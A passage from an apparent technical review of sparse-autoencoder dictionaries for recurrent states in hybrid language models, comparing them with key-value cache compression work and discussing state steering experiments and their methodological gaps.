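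Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the states and replaced each write with the strongest component of the rebuilt state. This cruder replacement did just as well in layer 9, beating deletion on 91.36% of swaps, compared with 91.25% for the rank-1 atoms. In hybrid models the strongest component is much the same whatever the text, so a replacement can apparently pass this test without representing anything specific to the text. The head's average write would be a useful extra control.

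A swap still does considerable damage. For a typical atom, it changed the model's most likely next token on about 40% of firings, compared with 63–70% for deletion. It's also unclear how much these writes matter, because two deletion results are hard to reconcile. Deleting one write in layer 9 moved the prediction by a median of 1.09 nats in the table above, but deleting every firing of the 222 similar atoms on 20 held-out passages raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

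The swap also tests the SAE on something it wasn't trained to do. The weight $a_i(t)$ describes how much of an atom the whole state contains, including what earlier tokens left there, but the test inserts that amount in place of one token's write. Because the SAE encodes the state, replacing the state would be a fairer test. Young appears to have done this for all 16 heads of layer 9 after 512 tokens of text, and perplexity on the next 512 tokens rose by 0.76%.

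This is the more encouraging result on whether SAEs work on crowded states, but it needs a baseline. The model's key-value cache was intact, and erasing recurrent states in similar hybrids barely affects recall. If the heads' states decay about as fast as in the median Qwen3-Next head, which loses half of a write in 22 tokens, the replaced state had faded before most of the 512 scored tokens. Measuring perplexity with the layer's states set to zero would show how much of the 0.76% is due to the dictionary.

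### Where the swap fails

Young repeated the test on four other models, one head in each:

| Model | Swaps | Median cosine of the similar atoms to the writes | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 0.152 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B, no forget gate | 395 | 0.997 | 48.3% |

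In the last three, the atom did no better than chance. The paper's discussion lists RWKV-7 as a success, and one appendix claims a rate above 89% for every size of Qwen3.5 tested, but the rates in the table contradict both statements. The cosines don't predict the outcome, since Mamba-2 passes with the lowest cosine and DeltaNet fails with one close to 1.

Young proposes that the shape of a model's write determines how well atoms align with it, and groups Mamba-2 with models with "diagonal" writes. But under the update rule given earlier, Mamba-2 adds an outer product of a value and a key, as Gated DeltaNet does, and only its decay is diagonal, so the difference between the two models needs another explanation.

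The failure on Qwen3.5-4B occurred even though its SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the small model's, $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Young concludes that in larger models an SAE can reconstruct a state well without matching its writes, and suggests a loss that rewards matching the writes. That may be right, but the lower error doesn't show that the larger model's SAE is better, because these are raw squared errors, which shrink when the numbers in a state are smaller. Within layer 9 of the small model, they vary about 40-fold from head to head, with the largest in head 4, and the 4-billion-parameter model's error would be unremarkable in that layer.

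DeltaNet's failure is the most informative for the capacity argument because DeltaNet has no forget gate, so its state keeps every write at full strength except for what the delta rule erases. In the state that Young examined, one component held 97.8% of the variance, and the effective rank was 1.02. Young suggests that this component sums the whole history, so the atom matches the average write rather than the latest one. A part shared by all keys and values would behave this way as it accumulated.

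Even so, an atom with a cosine of 0.997 to a write should replace it almost perfectly at the right scale. If the swaps used the six atoms that aligned this well, the scale must have been wrong, which is plausible because the weight reflects everything that has accumulated along the direction. If the swaps mostly used the 425 other living atoms, the cosine is irrelevant. Neither explanation requires the state to hold many features. The median effect of deletion in this head was also only 0.0002 nats, so there was little for any replacement to restore.

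### Thirty-two active atoms or a thousand?

Young used TopK to fix the number of active atoms at 32 rather than measuring it. In a second run on layer 9, head 4, Young used JumpReLU, which lets the number vary. On average, about 1,142 of the 2,048 atoms were active, and the error was about a quarter of that in the TopK run.

This number depends on the penalty used to train the SAE, so it can't be taken as the number of features in the state. A JumpReLU SAE stops removing atoms when the penalty saved by removing another one no longer outweighs the extra error, and the paper gives results for only one penalty strength. If the number did count the features in the state, it would be strong evidence for a high active count. The rough estimate for a median head in Qwen3-Next was 160, assuming five new features per token.

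That penalty was probably weak. Suppose the loss sums squared errors over the whole state and adds $10^{-5}$, the value Young reports, for each active atom. Going from 32 atoms to 1,142 lowers the squared error per state from about 0.36 to 0.09, or about 0.00024 per extra atom. On average, each extra atom reduces the error by about 24 times the penalty it adds, so atoms that contribute very little can stay active. If the training code scales the two terms differently, this ratio changes, but the number of active atoms still depends on the penalty.

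The states also vary in fewer ways than 1,142 active atoms would suggest. On the training data, their covariance had an effective rank of about 70. This measure can miss a long tail of weak directions, as it does for single states, so the true number of features might be larger. But a code that uses more than half of its dictionary for every state is closer to an ordinary change of coordinates than to a usefully sparse code, so its atoms are unlikely to match individual features.

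I therefore think the 1,142 reflects a weak penalty rather than the number of features. Still, 32 atoms leave out a good deal of structure that more atoms can capture. To estimate the number of active features, a researcher would need the errors at many settings between 32 and 1,142 atoms. If a state has about 160 active features, the error should fall quickly until the SAE can use about 160 atoms, and slowly after that. Young varied TopK only between 16 and 64 on this head.

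### Errors by layer

The state's energy is more spread out in later layers. The largest singular value is about 12 times the second largest in layer 1, 6.8 times in layer 9 and 3.0 times in layer 17. If a spread-out state contains more active features, a code with 32 atoms should do worse in layer 17. It does, both with unrestricted atoms and with rank-1 atoms:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
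|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value relative to the second | 12 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Error with unrestricted atoms ($\times 10^{-5}$) | 2.61 | 2.58 | 30.1 |
| Error with rank-1 atoms ($\times 10^{-5}$) | 2.83 | 2.69 | 52.8 |
| Rank-1 error relative to unrestricted | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.75 |

The errors in the two middle rows are again raw, so the error may jump in layer 17 only because that layer's states contain larger numbers. Layers 1 and 9 have almost the same error, although their singular-value ratios differ by nearly a factor of two.

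The last row avoids this problem because the scale cancels. The rank-1 restriction barely raises the error in layers 1 and 9, but raises it by 75% in layer 17. An unrestricted atom can represent a group of writes that tend to occur together, while a rank-1 dictionary needs several of its 32 atoms to do so. The larger increase in layer 17 therefore suggests that its states contain more such groups, as one would expect if more writes were strongly present at once. But three layers of one model are limited evidence, and the ratio of two singular values gives little information about the other 126. The swap test succeeded as often in layer 17 as in layer 9, despite the larger error.

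### Dead atoms and atoms that change with the seed

In the main SAE, only 316 of 2,048 atoms were alive, and the other 85% never fired on the validation texts. This is a poor dictionary by the usual standard. The JumpReLU run on the same states had only 16 dead atoms. The share of dead atoms also changed with the encoder and the length of training. With a matched-filter encoder, which computes an atom's weight as $u_i^\top S_t w_i$ using its own learned vectors, 93% of atoms were dead after a short run and 86% after a longer one on ten times as many states. For the ordinary SAE, the share rose from 87% to 93%. All of these runs used the same kind of state, so a high share of dead atoms on a recurrent state is weak evidence of crowding.

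The variation between training runs is more worrying. With different random seeds, the SAEs produced similar numbers of similar and dissimilar atoms, but fewer than 1% of the atoms matched at a cosine above 0.9. SAEs on transformers also vary between seeds, often sharing fewer than half their atoms, but they vary far less than this. It is doubtful that an atom found in only one run corresponds to something the model itself represents.

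Part of the gap comes from the measure. The cosine between two rank-1 matrices is the product of two cosines, one for each side:

$$\cos(u w^\top, u' w'^\top) = \cos(u, u')\,\cos(w, w')$$

Two atoms that agree at 0.9 on both sides therefore score only 0.81 and fail. If the comparison includes dead atoms, which would not be expected to agree, at most about 15% of the dictionary could match.

The overlap between neighbouring states also leaves fewer distinct training examples. With an effective window of 32 tokens, as in the median head of Qwen3-Next, only about 160,000 of the five million states have little overlap with each other. Crowding could also contribute to the instability. Training the same kind of dictionary on single writes from the same texts could help separate these causes. If those atoms also changed with the seed, summing the writes couldn't be the main cause.

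The paper and its appendices don't report how reconstruction changes with position in the text. The capacity argument needs this comparison most, because only the accumulated state should become more crowded as the text goes on. The JumpReLU SAE would make the comparison easy, since its number of active atoms can vary from token to token. If the average number of active atoms rose over the first few hundred tokens and then levelled off at the length set by the forget gates, that would be direct evidence that accumulation raises the count. The absolute level wouldn't matter much, so a weak sparsity penalty would do less harm here.

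### Dictionaries for key-value caches

Most work on sparse codes for transformer key-value caches aims to save memory, not to interpret the model. Storing each key and value as a short list of atoms and weights takes less memory than storing all 128 numbers.

In *Lexico*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) learned separate dictionaries for the keys and the values of each layer and shared them across inputs. Their encoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the weights each time it picks an atom. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 atoms and 32 active, the average relative error was 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a TopK SAE of the same size. The iterative encoder has a small advantage here, as it did on some other transformer activations.

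A random dictionary reached an error of 0.27. The learned dictionary fails to capture about 3% of a vector's energy, the SAE 4% and the random dictionary 7%. A code that uses 32 atoms for 128 numbers can approximate almost any vector, so a low error at this setting is weak evidence that the atoms correspond to features.

How many atoms a cached vector needs depends on the task. With 4,096 atoms and the latest 128 tokens left uncompressed, Kim and colleagues measured these scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks:

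| Active atoms per vector | Average LongBench score |
|---|---|
| No compression | 50.3 |
| 24 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 44.7 |

On grade-school mathematics, the score fell from 79.6 to 75.1 with 14 atoms and to 51.7 with 4. So a cached vector may need around 24 atoms for the model to work as usual. That is close to the most atoms that sparse optimization could be expected to recover uniquely in 128 dimensions, if the constant in the recovery bound is 1. A single cache entry is apparently not sparse enough for its features to be separated easily.

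Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Address Book*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on keys and values from Yi-6B, Mistral-7B and other transformers, with 32 atoms active in training. In a middle layer, keys reconstructed from their 8 strongest atoms had a cosine similarity of about 0.81 to the originals. They chose 8 atoms for keys and 16 for values, and report that perplexity and accuracy on standard tasks stay close to those of the original models. They suggest that the discarded atoms are mostly noise.

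But a cosine of 0.81 leaves out about a third of the key's energy, and perplexity often doesn't reflect a loss of recall. The long-text scores in *Lexico* suggest that some of the information 8 atoms miss is useful. The two studies also used different encoders and models, so the right number of atoms remains uncertain.

Some of the atoms are interpretable in the examples that Ma and colleagues give. In a late layer of Yi-6B, different atoms fire on "water" in a sentence about a river bank and on "money" in a sentence about depositing money. Their ten test cases illustrate the method but are too few to show what share of the dictionary is interpretable.

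If a recurrent layer's keys and values needed 8 and 16 active atoms respectively, as these cached ones do, each write would take $8 \times 16 = 128$ rank-1 atoms, one for each pairing. The 32 atoms in *WriteSAE* wouldn't cover a single write, and 1,142 atoms would cover about nine writes. An SAE can use fewer atoms by learning common keys and values as units, but then its atoms aren't single features. Active counts for rank-1 atoms and for cached vectors therefore aren't directly comparable, even before writes accumulate in the state.

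### Keys that move and dictionaries that go stale

A cache entry doesn't change once stored, but the same feature can enter the cache along different directions. Many transformers rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention can account for distance. In *CSR*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that these rotated keys shift with position, while unrotated keys from different positions are thoroughly mixed. They therefore build their dictionary from unrotated keys.

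This is a mild version of a problem in some recurrent states, where one feature may need several dictionary atoms because its direction changes as the write ages. In the transformer, the problem is easy to correct because the rotation is known exactly and affects each key separately. In a recurrent state with a delta rule, later tokens determine how an old write's direction changes, and by then the write has been added to others.

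A dictionary can also fit a long text poorly because the text differs from the dictionary's training data. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAD-KV*, studied this in models that produce long chains of reasoning, using dictionaries trained on Wikipedia text. Letting the dictionary add atoms during generation often helped. On a test of long-form reasoning, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 26% to 44% and Qwen3-4B's from 14% to 26%. The change of subject may matter as much as the length. Either way, an SAE's errors on a recurrent state could rise late in a text because of this mismatch rather than crowding. The same model's individual keys and values would make a good control, because they drift with the text but don't accumulate.

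Zhu and colleagues also found that 22.9% of 4,096 atoms went unused after one example prompt. These atoms aren't dead in the sense used for SAEs, since another prompt may use them. For cached keys and values with 8 active atoms each, the 256 atoms that scored highest in a single round of dot products included only 86% of those that orthogonal matching pursuit picked. An SAE encoder also makes only one pass, though its learned weights may do better than plain dot products.

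A model uses keys only by comparing them with queries, so reconstructing a key accurately isn't all that matters. A post on the forum LessWrong, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, points out that separate sparse codes for keys and queries reveal the concepts on each side but not how they interact. The same objection applies to the key side of a recurrent state, because an atom could account for much of the state's energy along directions that no query reads.

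### No matched comparison

Placed side by side, the two kinds of dictionary have little in common:

| Dictionary | Numbers to rebuild | Atoms | Atoms per dimension | Active atoms | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, state, TopK | 16,384 | 2,048 | 0.125 | 32 | Squared error $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Young, state, JumpReLU | 16,384 | 2,048 | 0.125 | 1,142 | Squared error $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
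| Kim and colleagues, keys and values, matching pursuit | 128 | 1,024 | 8 | 32 | Relative error 0.17 |
| Kim and colleagues, keys and values, SAE | 128 | 1,024 | 8 | 32 | Relative error 0.20 |
| Ma and colleagues, keys | 128 | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | Cosine 0.81 |

This table doesn't show whether recurrent states or key-value caches are easier to decompose. The first and fourth rows both use TopK SAEs with 32 active atoms, but one uses 32 weights to encode 16,384 numbers and the other uses 32 to encode 128. Their errors are in different units, and the raw error can't be converted to a relative one without the magnitude of the states. The models, training texts and atom shapes also differ.

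A result in the appendix of *WriteSAE* comes closer. Young trained a TopK SAE on the output of an attention layer in the same Qwen3.5-0.8B, also with 2,048 atoms and 32 active. At least 1,875 of its atoms were alive, compared with 316 for the recurrent state. This is the only direct hint that an SAE works worse on a recurrent state than on something in an attention layer. But the layer has already read this output from its cache, so it should be compared with the output of a recurrent layer. The two SAEs also come from different layers and have different kinds of atoms, and changing only the sparsity rule cut the share of dead atoms on the state from 85% to under 1%.

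SAEs work well on attention outputs in ordinary transformers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found sparse, interpretable features in these outputs across several families of models with up to 2 billion parameters.

No study appears to have trained the same kind of dictionary on a recurrent memory and a key-value cache in matched models. Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M would be natural candidates, since they share training data and a residual-stream width. Keys and values from single tokens are easy to match because Mamba has vectors that play the same roles. The accumulated state has no counterpart in a transformer, but a researcher could make one by multiplying each cached value by its key and adding up the products with a recurrent model's forget gates. If a dictionary did equally badly on this artificial state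 and on a real one, the summing itself would be the cause. If it did better on the real one, training has probably reduced the overlap between the recurrent model's writes.

### One state as a place to intervene

Fixed-size memories have attracted interpretability researchers because a recurrent layer stores all its information about earlier tokens in one state, so a single edit can affect all later tokens. A similar change to a key-value cache may require editing thousands of entries.

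Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, expected this to make recurrent models easier to steer. They started from a method for transformers that takes the average activations over examples of a behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of its opposite, and adds the difference to the residual stream. The recurrent models were not easier to steer this way. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and about 0.2 for a transformer of similar size trained on the same data.

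Paulo and colleagues then applied the same method to the state and called this *state steering*. It also changed the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV-v5, an earlier version of RWKV-7. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, because later writes to the state depend on the stream.

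State steering needs only one edit. In one example, the edit added half the difference between the states after "Use French" and after "Write in English" to RWKV-v5's state just before its answer. The model then told a story in French about a dog. This fits the later finding that hybrid models keep instructions about the language of an answer mainly in their recurrent states. The edit doesn't have to survive in the state for the whole story, because once the model has written a French sentence, that sentence makes the model likely to continue in French.

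Young steers the state more precisely, using a formula that predicts how a rank-1 edit will change a given token's score. The formula multiplies the fraction of the edit that remains after the forget gates act, the match between the edit's key side and the current query, and the match between the edit's value side and the token's output vector. In one test it explained 98% of the variance in the measured changes, although the appendix describes fitting the first factor to the data by least squares. For new edits, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of only 0.16.

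Even a rough direction can change the text a model generates. Young picked target tokens that the model ranked between 100th and 1,000th. He wrote the recommended direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write. The target appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third without the edit. Targets initially ranked below about 17,000th never appeared. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

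None of these edits uses the SAE's learned dictionary, because the direction comes from the model's output weights. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-4B that did use the dictionary, strengthening atoms that fire at sentence boundaries reduced the number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while random atoms didn't reduce it. A second attempt, with atoms meant to respond to proper nouns, left the number of capitalized words unchanged. Young found that no atom in that head clearly distinguished proper nouns from other tokens.

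Steering can succeed even when a state holds very many features in superposition. A steering vector for French comes from the difference between two states, or between averages over many states, so what they share cancels out, and averaging removes much of the rest. An SAE has to separate the features of a single state without this cancellation.
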